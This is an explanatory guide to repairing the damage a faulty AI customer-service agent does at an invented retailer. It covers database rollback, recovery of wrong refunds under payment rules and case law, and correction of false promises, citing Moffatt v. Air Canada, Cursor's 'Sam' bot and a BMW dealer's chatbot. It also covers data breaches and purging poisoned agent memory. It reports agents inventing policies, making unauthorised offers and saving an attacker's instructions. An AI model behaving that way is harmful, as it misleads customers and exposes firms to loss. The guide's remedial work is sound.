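A customer may also edit an address between the comparison and the repair. To avoid overwriting that edit, the program can send the database a single command that restores the old address only if the current address is still the one the agent wrote. If the customer has changed it, the command does nothing and the program sends the record to a person.

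The comparison requires the old value, which the agent's write destroys unless the system saves it first. *CoAgent* (2026), a paper on agents that work on the same data, proposes tools with three parts. The first saves what a reversal would need, the second makes the change, and the third can restore the earlier state. But CoAgent deletes the saved data once the session commits its work. That is too soon for the retailer, which should keep each old value as long as it keeps the log entry for the change.

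### Following the wrong value into other systems

Correcting the customer database doesn't correct whatever other systems have already done with the wrong address.

| Where the wrong address went | What remains after the database repair | Further repair |
|---|---|---|
| Courier's system | Labels and delivery instructions with the wrong address | Reprint the label, redirect the parcel or send a replacement |
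| Marketing and billing systems | Their own copies of the address | Correct each copy |
| Sales and tax reports | Orders counted in the wrong region | Run the report again and send it to everyone who received the old one |
| Automatic rules | A changed delivery fee, or an account locked after a fraud check | Reverse each result separately |

The retailer should deal with open orders first, because a wrong address with no open order does no harm until the customer next buys something. Suppose 14 of the 90 customers have ordered something since the agent's change, and five of their parcels are still in the warehouse. Staff may have only an hour to relabel those five. The retailer can ask the courier to redirect any of the other nine that are still on the road. If one has already reached a stranger, the retailer may need to replace the goods and find out whether the parcel revealed personal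 information.

Copies of the wrong data can also undo the repair. Many firms synchronise their customer and marketing databases every night, and if the marketing system's copy takes priority, it will overwrite the corrected address with the wrong one. Staff should pause the synchronisation, correct the system that supplies the others, and then restart the synchronisation to spread the correction. They may still have to correct systems that receive data only once, such as the courier's.

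The repair can set off automatic rules. If the database emails a confirmation after every address change, 78 restorations will send 78 customers a message about a change they didn't make. A fraud check might also lock an account whose address has changed twice in a week. Staff should turn off these rules only for the repair program's changes.

### Verifying the repair

Before changing anything, staff should run the program in a preview mode that lists every proposed repair. The list should contain 78 addresses, with the other 12 left for a person to handle. Staff can then save a fresh backup, repair five records, inspect them and continue with the remaining 73. The program should have its own account and log each old and new value, so that staff can reverse its changes if the repair is wrong.

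Afterwards, staff should check that all 78 records contain the intended address and that the program's account has changed nothing else. They also need to confirm that valid later changes survived, because Waghmare and Sufi's database test showed that a table can match its original state after losing another user's work. The researchers specified which parts of each system they would compare. For Git, they included the files and any unfinished merge but left out some internal logs. The retailer needs a similar list so that one employee doesn't report the repair as finished while another is still waiting for the billing system's copy.

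Repairing every record on a list of known errors may still leave others wrong if the list was incomplete. Suppose the faulty version changed 240 addresses, and staff judged 150 of the changes correct and repaired the other 90. A second employee rechecks 50 of the 150, chosen at random, and finds no mistakes. If eight of the 150 were wrong, the chance of missing all of them would be about 3.5%, so there are probably fewer than eight. Rechecking all 150 at three minutes each would take seven and a half hours, which is reasonable if the retailer sells medicine.

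Staff should use evidence from outside the database for these checks, such as the customer's request or a recent delivery confirmation. Comparing the database only with its own backups would miss an address that was already out of date. Staff should recheck the repaired addresses the next morning, after the nightly synchronisation has run, in case another system has put the wrong ones back.

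## Recovering refunds and other payments

The invented retailer can correct an address in its own database, but it has wrongly refunded $1,800 to 30 customers. A few of the refunds may still be in transit. The rest of the money is in the customers' accounts, and recovering it depends on the payment system's rules, the law and the customers' willingness to return it.

### When a refund becomes final

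A card refund goes through four stages:

1. The agent calls the refund tool, and the gateway can still refuse or hold the request.
2. The gateway sends the request to the payment processor, the company that handles card payments for the retailer.
3. The processor submits the refund to the customer's bank or card issuer.
4. The customer sees the credit.

According to Stripe's *Refund and cancel payments*, customers usually see the credit about five to ten business days after the business starts the refund. Businesses can cancel some card refunds, but only for a much shorter time, which Stripe's *Canceling a refund* describes as a "very short window" without giving a figure. If the refund follows soon after the purchase, Stripe may process it by removing the original charge from the customer's statement, in which case nobody can cancel it.

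An employee has to cancel a card refund by hand in Stripe's web dashboard. The retailer can't build this step into its kill switch because software can cancel a refund only while the refund is on hold for the customer to do something, as Stripe's *Cancel a refund* explains. Stripe's *Refund bank transfer payments* says that some bank transfer refunds are on hold until the customer submits bank details. Fintoc, another processor, allows cancellation only before it starts paying out the money.

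The retailer's faulty version issued a wrong refund every 72 minutes on average. Assuming a refund can be cancelled for an hour, staff would on average stop fewer than one of the 30, and only if they recognised it as wrong within that hour. Staff can therefore reliably stop a card refund only before the gateway sends it, for example during the 12-hour hold described earlier.

### What each payment system allows

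The rules below are those of the United States. ACH, the Automated Clearing House, moves money between US bank accounts in batches. A wire is a single transfer from bank to bank.

| Payment | Who can reverse it | Time limit | Accepted grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card refund through Stripe | An employee of the business | A "very short" window | Any, if the refund is still cancellable |
| ACH credit or debit | The business, through its bank | Five banking days after settlement | A duplicate; the wrong recipient, amount or date; some final wages |
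| Wire | The sender, until the bank accepts the order; afterwards only if the bank agrees or a system rule allows it | No fixed number of days | Once the recipient's bank has accepted: no authority, a duplicate, a recipient who wasn't entitled, or too large a sum |
| Instant payment on the RTP network | Nobody; the recipient's bank may return it on request | Usually ten banking days to answer the request | Any, for the request |
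| Store credit | The retailer | Until the customer spends it | The retailer's own terms and consumer law |

The grounds for reversing an ACH payment come from *Reversals and Enforcement* by Nacha, the association that writes the network's rules. According to Grasshopper Bank's *ACH Reversals*, which gives the wording more closely, the amount or recipient must differ from what the "Originator" (the business that sent the payment) intended.

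This wording covers some of an agent's errors but not others. If the retailer pays refunds by ACH and an old agent confuses cents with dollars, paying $6,000 instead of $60, the retailer can reverse the payment because the amount is wrong. It can also reverse a second refund that an agent issued after restarting from a checkpoint, because that payment is a duplicate. But the wording does not cover a $60 refund that the agent granted after the return period had ended, because the right customer received the amount the agent requested. The retailer might argue that it never intended to pay, whatever its software did, but that reading would let a business reverse almost any payment it regretted, which the rules are meant to prevent.

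Even a permitted reversal can fail, because the customer's bank doesn't have to process it and may return it if the account is short of money, according to Nacha's *RMAG Originator Essentials* (2024). In that case, the business may try again within the same five banking days, as The Clearing House's *Payments Pulse* (2021) explains, and it must make a reasonable attempt to notify the customer.

If the retailer reverses a payment for a reason that isn't on the list, the customer can complain in writing, and the bank has about 60 days to send the reversal back. Nacha can also penalise the business. It may treat a wilful or reckless violation as egregious if the violation involves at least 500 payments, or several payments worth at least $500,000 in total. The maximum fine is $500,000 per occurrence. The invented retailer's 30 refunds are far below these thresholds, but a large firm whose software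 reversed every payment made by a faulty agent could reach them.

The retailer can instead have its bank ask the customer's bank to return the money. Nacha's *Risk Management Topics* (2024) describes a rule that allows such requests for any reason. The customer's bank may refuse, but it must answer within ten banking days. Nacha's *ACH Operations Bulletin #1-2024* (2024) gives 1 April 2025 as the date this requirement took effect.

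The grounds for cancelling a wire are broader. *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (New York State Senate, 2025) reproduces a section of New York's commercial code under which a sender's mistake can justify cancellation if the recipient wasn't entitled to the payment. That could cover a refund outside the policy. But the bank usually has to agree, and the sender may owe it expenses, including lawyers' fees, even if the cancellation fails, so this isn't practical for a $60 refund.

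Instant payments are the hardest to recover. The Clearing House (2023), which runs the RTP network, describes RTP payments as final once the receiving side accepts them. Visions Federal Credit Union's *What if I send an instant payment transaction to the incorrect account number?* gives customers the same warning about FedNow, the Federal Reserve's instant payment service. A retailer that offers instant refunds should therefore lower the limit on what its agent can pay without approval.

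The retailer can cancel unspent store credit, so it could let the agent issue only store credit and leave card refunds to staff. But customers entitled to their money back would then have to wait for an employee.

### The law of mistaken payment

A payment can be final for the banks while the recipient still has a legal duty to return it. In *Citibank v. Brigade* (2022), the Second Circuit, a US federal appeals court, set out New York's rule that someone who pays money by mistake to a person who isn't entitled to it can generally recover it, even if the payer was careless. The recipient has two main defences. Change of position applies if the recipient relied on the payment in such a way that returning it would be unjust. Discharge for value protects a creditor who received the money in payment of a debt, made no misrepresentation and had no notice of the mistake.

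The case arose from human error and involved no AI agent. Citibank administered a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon. On 11 August 2020, it meant to send the lenders $7.8 million in interest, but it also sent $894 million of its own money, the whole outstanding principal. To keep the principal inside the bank, an employee had to fill in three fields on a form, but he filled in only one. Two colleagues who checked the transaction misunderstood the form in the same way. The software warned that money would leave the bank but didn't show how much, and since the interest was supposed to leave, an employee clicked "yes".

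Staff noticed the mistake the next morning during a routine comparison of accounts. They first suspected the software, and asked for the money back that afternoon. Lenders returned about $385 million, but ten investment managers refused to return about $500 million. They had a strong reason to keep it, because Revlon appeared insolvent and its loan was trading at 20–30% of face value.

The trial court ruled for the managers on 16 February 2021 (Choate, 2022). It relied on *Banque Worms*, a 1991 New York decision. In that case, a bank mistakenly repaid a client's loan, and the lender kept nearly $2 million because the loan was due and the lender had no reason to suspect an error.

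The appeals court overturned the ruling in September 2022. Revlon's loan wasn't due for another three years, so the lenders weren't yet entitled to the money. They also had plenty of warning:

- Citibank had given no notice of an early repayment, although the contract required it.
- Revlon didn't seem to have the money.
- Revlon could have bought back the loan much more cheaply on the market.
- Four days earlier, Revlon had begun an exchange of other debt in order to avoid having to repay this loan early.

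The managers said they had believed the payment was intentional, but the court's test was whether a prudent person who stood to lose money from a mistake would have checked. It concluded that such a person would have phoned Citibank, and it sent the case back to the trial court.

American Banker's *Citigroup wins appeal in $500 million Revlon transfer case* reports that Citigroup's chief executive called the payment a "massive unforced error" and pointed to manual processes that needed automating. Automation could have removed the confusing form, but the incident also shows that three approvals offer little protection when all the approvers share a misunderstanding. If the invented retailer's staff approve refunds, their screen should show the amount, recipient and reason, and they should check these against the order.

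### Wrong facts and wrongly applied policies

The retailer's claim is strongest where the agent got a fact wrong, for example by refunding the wrong customer or treating a delivered parcel as lost. It is weaker where the agent had the facts right but misapplied the policy, for example by allowing 60 days for returns instead of 30. The customer can then argue that the retailer made an exception, as shops often do. If the agent offered the refund to settle a complaint, the customer may also argue that there was a binding agreement, which makes the law on promises relevant too.

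The Second Circuit states the rule for mistakes of fact, although it also cites a New York decision that takes mistakes of law into account. An agent's misreading of a retailer's own returns policy doesn't fit neatly into either category. Citibank could also show what its employees believed, whereas nobody at the retailer had any belief about the individual refunds. A court might still treat the retailer as mistaken, but the Citibank decision doesn't settle the question.

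Before asking a customer to repay a refund, staff should check whether she was owed the money for another reason. If a kettle was faulty, the customer may be entitled to the $60 even though the agent cited a policy that doesn't exist. A customer may also have changed position because of the refund. If the agent told her she didn't need to return the kettle and she threw it away, demanding repayment might leave her without the kettle or the money.

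### When writing off is cheaper

Even a valid claim may cost more to pursue than it brings in. The expected gain from asking one customer to repay is

G = s · A − h − d · D − m · M

where

- s is the probability that the customer repays;
- A is the amount of the refund;
- h is the handling cost;
- d is the probability of a dispute, and D its cost;
- m is the probability that the request drives the customer away, and M the future profit lost.

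For the invented retailer, A averages $60. The other figures are assumptions. Half the customers repay, handling each request costs $8, one request in 20 leads to a dispute costing $40, and one customer in ten leaves, which loses the retailer $150 in future profit. The gain is then $30 − $8 − $2 − $15 = $5 per customer, or $150 for all 30. At these rates three customers would leave, and losing a fourth would cancel the gain.

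Pursuing a refund costs the retailer $25 per customer and half the customers repay, so it breaks even on a refund of $50. It should pursue larger refunds and write off smaller ones, even if the average refund is above $50. Suppose the 30 refunds consist of 20 for $30 and ten for $120, an average of $60. Pursuing the ten large ones gains $350, while pursuing the 20 small ones loses $200.

A polite email with no reminders may work better for the small refunds. Assume it costs $1, a fifth of customers repay, one in 50 leaves and nobody disputes it. The retailer gains $2 on each $30 refund, or $40 on all 20. If it also pursues the ten large refunds, its total gain is $390, only 22% of the $1,800. A firm that sets its loss limit on the assumption that it will recover half may therefore let a faulty agent run too long.

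These results depend heavily on how many customers repay, and there is little evidence about that. There seems to be no well-documented case of a firm reclaiming refunds that an AI agent issued, though some firms may have done so quietly, since they have little reason to publicise it. The lenders Citibank paid by mistake returned about 43% of the principal without a court order, but professional investors with hundreds of millions of dollars at stake are a poor guide to how shoppers would respond to a request for $60.

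### Accounts and tax

A refund normally cancels all or part of a sale. If the customer wasn't owed the refund, the sale may still stand, and recording the payment as an ordinary return would then understate the retailer's revenue. If the retailer's software adds returned goods to stock automatically, the stock count will also include items that never came back.

Tax records can have the same problem. If the 30 refunds include sales tax, assumed here to be 8%, the retailer may have deducted about $133 too much from the tax it owes. Stripe tells businesses that record sales in its tax software to record refunds there too, so staff may have to correct the refund entries in more than one system.

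While the retailer tries to recover the money, it would usually record the amount it expects to receive as a debt owed to it and the rest as a loss. If it lets customers keep the refunds, some tax authorities may treat the refunds as price reductions, which could lower the tax after all. The treatment varies by place, and the retailer's accountant should decide it before staff change the records.

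### Fraud and repeated exploitation

Some recipients may have obtained refunds by deception. Modern Retail's *From Boll & Branch to Bogg* cites an estimate by the US National Retail Federation and the returns company Happy Returns that about 14% of retail returns are fraudulent. If that rate held for the invented retailer, about 15 of the 105 refunds in the faulty period would be based on false claims, including some that staff had judged correct. The article also describes a customer of the bedding company Boll & Branch who submitted apparently AI-generated photos of torn sheets. The customer never replied when staff asked to see the damage on a video call.

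An agent's weakness is easy to exploit repeatedly, because a request that works once may work for anyone who copies it. Hindustan Times' *Internet mocks business owner for using AI* recounts an unverified Reddit post in which a shop owner says a chatbot let a customer bargain a discount up from 25% to 80% on an order worth more than £8,000. People could also test a refund agent this way.

The retailer's wrong refunds came at a steady rate, which suggests that customers were not sharing a trick for getting them. If 20 of the 30 had come in the last six hours, in reply to similarly worded requests, staff should suspect a shared trick. They should then block refunds before contacting anyone, because more people could learn how to exploit the error from a message about it.

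Stripe limits what a fraudster can take by allowing refunds only to the original payment method and capping total refunds at the original charge. But customers who paid by bank debit may receive their money twice if the retailer issues a refund while their bank is returning the payment. Staff should look for both credits, because the refund may look correct by itself.

The decision to reclaim a refund also changes if the customer deceived the retailer. Discharge for value doesn't protect someone who made a misrepresentation, and the retailer needn't worry about losing that person's business. But fraudsters are less likely to repay. If only a fifth repaid, and handling and disputes still cost $10 per case, the retailer would again break even on a $50 refund. It may achieve more by closing the accounts involved. Staff need evidence of a lie before accusing anyone, because a customer who honestly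 asked for a refund outside the policy and got one hasn't deceived the retailer.

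## Promises and messages that customers have received

Unlike a refund, which a customer can return, an email can't be taken back once the customer has read it. The invented retailer's 45 faulty emails promised customers with late parcels 20% off their next order, and some of those customers may already have ordered. The retailer has to work out what it owes them and then correct what it said.

### Recall and delayed sending

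Once the recipient's mail server accepts an email, the sender normally can't delete it. Microsoft Outlook's recall command therefore works mainly between colleagues in the same organisation. It might withdraw an agent's message to the retailer's warehouse staff before anyone reads it, but it can't remove one from a customer's private mailbox.

Gmail waits up to 30 seconds before sending a message, and its "undo send" button cancels the message during that time. The button can't recall a message that has been sent either. The retailer could send routine order updates at once and hold only emails that mention a discount, refund or other benefit until an employee has read them. The filter would miss promises in unexpected wording, and the employee would need to know the policy.

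The retailer has more control over a link or a voucher code than over the text of an email, because it can correct the linked page or cancel the code. The customer may still remember the promise or have a screenshot of it. Once she has read the promise, the retailer can only correct it and deal with whatever she has done since.

### When a firm must stand by its agent's words

The law differs between countries. The table gives a simplified outline for common-law systems, such as those of England and most of Canada and the United States.

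| Legal rule | Main test | The promised 20% discount |
|---|---|---|
| Apparent authority | Did the firm lead a reasonable customer to believe that the agent could make the promise? | Probably, since the email came from the retailer's own address and the discount is an ordinary size |
| Contract | Did the customer accept an offer and give something in return? | Probably, once she places an order because of it; until then, the retailer can usually withdraw the offer by telling her |
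| Negligent misrepresentation | Did the firm carelessly say something untrue that the customer reasonably relied on, at a cost to her? | Only if relying on the email left her worse off |
| Consumer law | Did the firm mislead its customers? | Possibly, even if few of them lost money |

The retailer can't escape a promise just by showing that it never allowed its agent to offer discounts. Apparent authority depends on what the firm led customers to believe, and customers can't see the agent's instructions. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that this doctrine already covers chatbots and puts the risk on the party best able to prevent the harm. But the doctrine developed around human agents, and a court might instead treat an AI agent's words as the firm's own statement.

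Many firms warn customers that their AI can make mistakes. Hinojosa argues that standard disclaimers shouldn't defeat a customer's claim. An article on the legal website Mondaq treats a disclaimer as one fact among several. It carries less weight if the chatbot has access to the customer's account, answers without qualification and makes staff hard to reach. The retailer's agent knows each customer's order and writes in the retailer's name, so a warning at the bottom of its emails would probably not help the retailer much.

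The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) enforces consumer law. Its *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) says a firm is as responsible for its agent's conduct as for an employee's, even if another company supplied the agent. A firm that breaks consumer law could be fined up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and may have to compensate customers. The CMA tells firms to fix a faulty agent quickly, especially if it deals with many people or with vulnerable customers, but doesn't explain how to correct what the agent has already told them.

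A firm may be able to escape a contract if the customer knew, or in some places should have known, that the offer was a mistake. Lawyers call this unilateral mistake. A customer who sees a $1,000 television priced at $1 has good reason to suspect an error. But shops often give 20% off to apologise for a late parcel, so this defence probably wouldn't help the retailer.

Special rules for electronic agents don't help the firm much either. According to the law firm Proskauer, every US state except New York has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act. West Virginia Legislature's *§39A-1-10. Effect of change or error*, that state's version of the act's rule on errors, lets an individual undo their own mistake in dealing with a firm's automated system. This could protect a customer who accidentally ordered ten kettles, but not a retailer whose agent invented a discount. Maine Legislature's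 *MRS Title 10, §9410. Effect of change or error* states that other law, including the law of mistake, governs errors outside the special rules.

UNCITRAL's *Model Law on Automated Contracting*, a text from the UN's trade law commission that countries may choose to enact, does deal with a firm's unexpected actions. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it attributes an automated system's action to the person using the system, and an unexpected outcome alone doesn't change that. Under an optional article, the other party can't rely on the action if two conditions both hold:

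- the firm could not reasonably have expected the action;
- the other party knew, or should have known, that the firm didn't expect it.

The retailer would probably fail the second test because its customers had no reason to doubt the discount. It might also fail the first because firms now know that language models sometimes invent policies.

### *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

The best-known ruling on a chatbot's false statement to a customer is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

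Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at the normal price and first applied for the reduced fare six days after booking. Air Canada didn't pay. When Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chat the following February, an employee admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link.

The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed its customer a duty of care and hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the answer and wouldn't have flown at the last minute at full fare. The tribunal rejected three of the airline's main arguments:

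- Air Canada said it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, so the airline was responsible for what it said.
- Air Canada pointed to the correct information on the linked page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or check one against the other.
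- Air Canada relied on its contract terms, but didn't submit the relevant ones.

Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 with the reduced fare. The tribunal awarded the difference, C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. Moffatt received about what the chatbot had promised, even though the claim was for careless misinformation rather than a broken promise. Air Canada also wanted to deduct a $200 coupon, but had no evidence that Moffatt accepted it. The retailer likewise shouldn't assume that sending an unrequested voucher settles a claim.

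The ruling has limited weight. As Mondaq points out, it doesn't bind US courts. The law professor Steve Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a "low-level decision" with a rather superficial analysis. Moffatt had no lawyer, and an employee represented the airline. The tribunal did not rule on apparent authority or on whether the chatbot's answer formed a contract. Another firm might have a stronger defense if it produced contract terms that exclude liability. But the tribunal applied ordinary rules on careless statements, so other courts could reach the same result without a new law on AI.

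### A later Chinese ruling and guidance on English law

A Chinese court reached the opposite result on different facts. Li (2026), in *AI Chatbot Promised User US$14,000, Court Says It Doesn't Have to Pay*, describes a man surnamed Liang who used an AI platform to look up a university for a sibling. The chatbot gave false information about a campus, insisted it was right and promised to pay him 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. Liang sued the developer for 9,999 yuan. The Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim, and neither side appealed.

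The court held that an AI can't make a legally binding expression of intent. Sixth Tone reports that it also found the developer hadn't authorised the system to express intent on the company's behalf. The court gave weight to the developer's warnings about inaccurate answers. According to Digital Watch's *Chinese court limits liability for AI hallucinations*, Liang failed to show that the false information had harmed him.

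The point about authority matters most for the invented retailer, because it put its agent in charge of telling customers about refunds and returns, while Liang's chatbot answered general questions and made an absurd bet. A court that asked what the firm had authorised could treat the two differently. The court's first reason in Liang's case is broader. If other courts adopted it, it could also protect firms that use AI agents for customer service.

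English courts haven't decided whether an AI can make a statement on a company's behalf, according to the law firm Enyo Law's summary of a legal statement by the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce (UKJT), an industry-led group. The group concludes that a company may be liable if it presents a chatbot as communicating on its behalf. Another law firm, Freshfields, adds that negligence may lie in how people designed, tested and deployed the system. CMS's *UKJT consultation* notes that the consultation draft left out contract formation, which makes the statement less useful on promises.

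### Three disputes that ended without a ruling

In 2026, Zack Giacomelli asked the dealership BMW Toronto to buy back his 2021 car, which needed major repairs. An AI chatbot called Quinn offered him C$27,162.79 and booked an appointment to complete the deal. Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026) explains that the chatbot had confused the amount he owed on his car loan with the price the dealership would pay. An employee noticed the mistake and withdrew the offer.

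The dealership valued the car at about C$20,000, according to Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000*. Giacomelli said he hadn't known that Quinn was an AI. The Miami Herald reports that he had accepted the offer before the dealership withdrew it. The dealership reinstated the offer after the broadcaster CBC contacted it.

The second dispute comes from the UK shop owner's unverified account of a chatbot that gave a customer 80% off. According to Hinojosa, who draws on the original Reddit post, the customer spent an hour persuading the chatbot to create and increase the discount. When the shop's system rejected the code, the customer paid a deposit and put the code in the order's comments. The owner cancelled the order, refunded the deposit and explained that the code was invalid.

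In April 2025, users of Cursor, an AI coding tool, were logged out when they switched devices, and some asked customer support why. Goldman (2025), in *A customer support AI went rogue*, reports that a bot signing itself "Sam" told them by email that this was expected under a new login policy, but no such policy existed. As the story spread, users reported cancelling their subscriptions. Cofounder Michael Truell then apologised on Reddit for an incorrect answer from an AI support bot and said the company was investigating a bug that caused the logouts.

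| | BMW Toronto | UK shop | Cursor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliance | The customer accepted, but the reports mention no spending based on the offer | The customer paid a deposit, which the shop refunded | Some users cancelled |
| Obviousness of the error | Low: the price was about a third too high, for a used car that is hard to value | High: the discount was 80%, and the code didn't work | Low: a new login policy is plausible |
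| Customer's conduct | Asked for a price | Pressed for a larger discount for an hour | Asked for an explanation |
| Outcome | The dealership honoured the offer | The shop cancelled the order | The company corrected the statement publicly |

The BMW Toronto customer has the strongest case. The UK shop's customer has the weakest, because the code was rejected before they paid, which was a clear warning. Cancelling the order and refunding the deposit also left that customer with little or no loss. Cursor had no promise to honour, but it needed to tell its users the truth quickly, including those who had only read about the policy online.

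These outcomes don't show what a court would have decided. Publicity may have mattered more than the law at BMW Toronto and Choice Home Warranty. Choice Home Warranty's chatbot agreed to pay a customer $3,000 towards a new air conditioner, according to KSL's *What is a company's obligation when AI chatbot makes a promise*. The company refused to pay, then changed its mind after a KSL reporter contacted it. An employee had told the customer that the AI had been running for about a week and was giving people wrong information. If so, other customers may have received false promises but never called a reporter, and a firm that repairs only the cases that reach the press will miss them.

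### Sorting the 45 emails

The hypothetical retailer should first find out which customers have acted on the promise. Staff can search for later orders, replies and withdrawn complaints. Suppose they find three groups, and the discount is worth $16 on an average order of $80.

| Customers | What the records show | Response | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | They ordered after the email and paid full price | Refund 20% of the order | $128 |
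| 5 | They dropped a complaint in return for the discount | Honour the discount | Up to $80 |
| 32 | No sign that they have acted | Correct the policy, then withdraw or honour the discount | About $205 if honoured and 40% use it |

The first two groups have the strongest claims. The eight who ordered can argue that they accepted an offer. The five who dropped a complaint gave something up for the discount, so the promise may already be binding even though they haven't ordered anything.

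The retailer can probably withdraw the offer to the other 32, but that may not be worthwhile. Honouring it costs an average of $6.40 per customer (0.4 × $16). If losing a customer costs $150 in future profit, as assumed for the refunds, withdrawal is cheaper only if it drives away fewer than about 4% of them. Some of these customers may also have relied on the offer in ways the records don't show. For example, one may have turned down a cheaper kettle elsewhere because she expected 20% off.

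The retailer should treat the other 20 customers, who received the promise from the restored version, in the same way. If all 65 used the discount, it would cost the retailer $1,040.

A refund is sometimes a better remedy than honouring the promise. Suppose the agent had told a customer that a $200 coffee machine came with free coffee for life. The retailer could offer to collect the machine at its own expense and refund the full price. This would put the customer roughly where she would have been without the false statement, but she may still argue that the retailer owes her the coffee. If she had spent an hour talking the agent into the promise, the retailer would have a better reason to refuse.

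Some false statements can't be honoured. If the agent has told a customer that a faulty heater is safe to use, staff should phone her immediately, because she might not read an email in time.

### What a correction must say

A correction should identify the false statement, give the correct policy and explain what the firm will do about it. It should also ask whether the customer has already acted on the mistake. If the retailer chooses to honour the discount for the 32, it could write:

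> On 4 May, we emailed you that customers with late parcels get 20% off their next order. We have no such policy, and our AI agent wrote the email by mistake. Because we promised you the discount, we will take 20% off one order you place by 31 August. The discount will appear at checkout when you log in. If you have already ordered, or made other plans because of our email, you can reply to this message, and a member of staff will read your reply and help you put things right. Any other vouchers you have are still valid.

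An email correcting what an agent told a customer about a discount should mention the discount in the subject line, since the customer may ignore a message headed "Service update". The email should say which part was wrong, because "you may have received inaccurate information" would leave the customer guessing. It shouldn't ask for bank details, because an unexpected message about money can look like a scam.

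If the retailer withdraws the discount instead, the email should state the date it stops applying and confirm that the retailer will honour it on earlier orders. The eight customers who have already ordered need a different message that gives the amount and date of their refund.

Employees should write the correction and handle the replies, because a customer's question at Who Gives A Crap went back to the agent that was repeating the mistake. Mondaq also warns that a chatbot can reply politely to a legally important message, such as "I dispute this transaction", without passing it to the right department. Depending on the law and the channel, the message may start a formal process with a deadline. Staff should look for such messages in the agent's old conversations as well as in replies to the correction.

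Before sending the follow-up message, the retailer should make sure that the agent can't repeat the false promise. Staff should also add a note to each customer's record, so that whoever answers the next enquiry knows what the retailer has agreed to. A public notice makes sense if the false policy has spread beyond the people who received the emails, as happened at Cursor.

### Messages that disclose personal data

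Suppose one of the 45 emails also contained another customer's name, address and order for medicine. The retailer now has to deal with both the customer who received the information and the customer it was about. Staff should ask the recipient not to use or forward the email, to delete it, and to confirm that she has done so. The request shouldn't repeat the disclosed details. Her confirmation lowers the risk, but it doesn't prove that no copy exists.

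The retailer may also have to notify others. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a firm must report a personal data breach to the data protection authority without undue delay and, where feasible, within 72 hours of becoming aware of it. It needn't report a breach that is unlikely to put people's rights and freedoms at risk. If the risk is high, it must normally also tell the people whose data it disclosed, without undue delay. An order for medicine can reveal an illness, so the retailer would have to treat this email as a greater risk than one that revealed an order for a kettle.

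The notice to the affected customer must describe in plain language what happened, the likely consequences and what the retailer is doing about it, and give a contact for questions. If the retailer doesn't have all the details within 72 hours, it can send the authority the rest later, so it shouldn't delay its report until it has traced every conversation. It must also keep its own record of breaches that it doesn't have to report.

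A supplier that handles data on the retailer's behalf must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay. The contract should name someone who is available at weekends, because the 72 hours include them. Rules differ elsewhere. Many US state laws, for example, require notice only for certain kinds of data, such as social security or bank account numbers, so the same email might require notice in one place but not in another. The retailer should check the law where each affected customer lives.

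## Removing faulty memories and agent-written knowledge

The invented retailer could correct all 65 false promises and still send new ones the next day, because the false policy stayed in its agent's memory after the rollback. Staff have to find and remove the policy everywhere it is stored, preferably without deleting what the agent has learned correctly.

### Where agents keep what they learn

Ding and colleagues divide agents' memories into records of past events, facts, preferences and learned procedures. Agents also store working records that affect what they do later, such as unfinished tasks, permissions and rules for when to act unprompted. The same information can end up in several forms, including documents in company systems that other people use.

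| Form | Invented retail example | Why deleting the note may not be enough |
|---|---|---|
| Note | "Customers with late parcels get 20% off their next order" | The agent may have saved the policy again in other words |
| Summary | The nightly summary of delivery policies lists the discount | The summary is a separate text |
| Search index | A numerical code for the note's meaning, stored with a copy of its text | A search can still return the copy |
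| Learned procedure | "For a late parcel, apologise, check the tracking and offer 20% off" | The agent follows the steps without looking up the policy |
| Shared company system | A help article or support ticket that mentions the discount | Staff and other agents read it and may copy it |

Text can gain authority as it moves between these places. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* describes how an observation can become evidence, then an instruction, then a workflow rule. At the retailer, an invented discount became a saved policy and then a line in the nightly summary. Nobody had approved the discount, but a reader of the summary would have no reason to doubt it.

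An agent can also leave out a limiting condition when it saves text. In an example from *MemSecBench*, an attacker's document tells an agent to use a temporary payment procedure until 30 June. The agent saves the payment details without the date, and on 13 July it sends a payment to an obsolete account. A genuine one-week offer at the retailer could become a permanent policy in the same way.

Eight of the restored version's 20 false promises came from the summary alone, so deleting only the note would not have prevented them. The agent might also have read the summary and saved the policy as a new note.

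### What memory systems can undo

Few memory systems help with this kind of repair. Of the 435 works that Ding and colleagues examined, 269 deal with retrieving memories, 66 with forgetting them and only 27 with any form of rollback. Rollback here includes reverting a stored fact, compensating for a half-finished task, and undoing an outside effect such as a payment, so probably fewer than 27 could help with the retailer's note. The survey doesn't claim to cover every system, however.

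Some systems "forget" by gradually lowering the ranking of memories that the agent rarely uses instead of deleting them, so the right query can still retrieve them.

Delete commands can also behave unexpectedly. *memorywire* (Munirathinam, 2026) proposes a common format for storing and deleting memories and tests it with connectors to five storage systems. Deleting a chosen record had no effect in Cognee, because its public interface doesn't reveal the record numbers it uses internally. In three of the five systems, an expiry command given without conditions applied to every memory. Staff should therefore try a deletion on a copy of the memory first, and check afterwards which records remain.

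### Four repairs compared

Suppose the retailer's shared memory held 500 correct notes before the faulty release. The faulty version added 40, including the false policy. Over the next day, the restored version added 20, including one that says customers like the late-parcel discount. The other 58 new notes are correct. The nightly summary is stored separately.

| Repair | What it removes | What it loses | What it can miss |
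|---|---|---|---|
| Wipe everything | All 560 notes | 558 correct notes | The summary and copies in company systems |
| Restore a snapshot from before the release | The 60 new notes | 58 correct notes | The summary, and any older errors in the snapshot |
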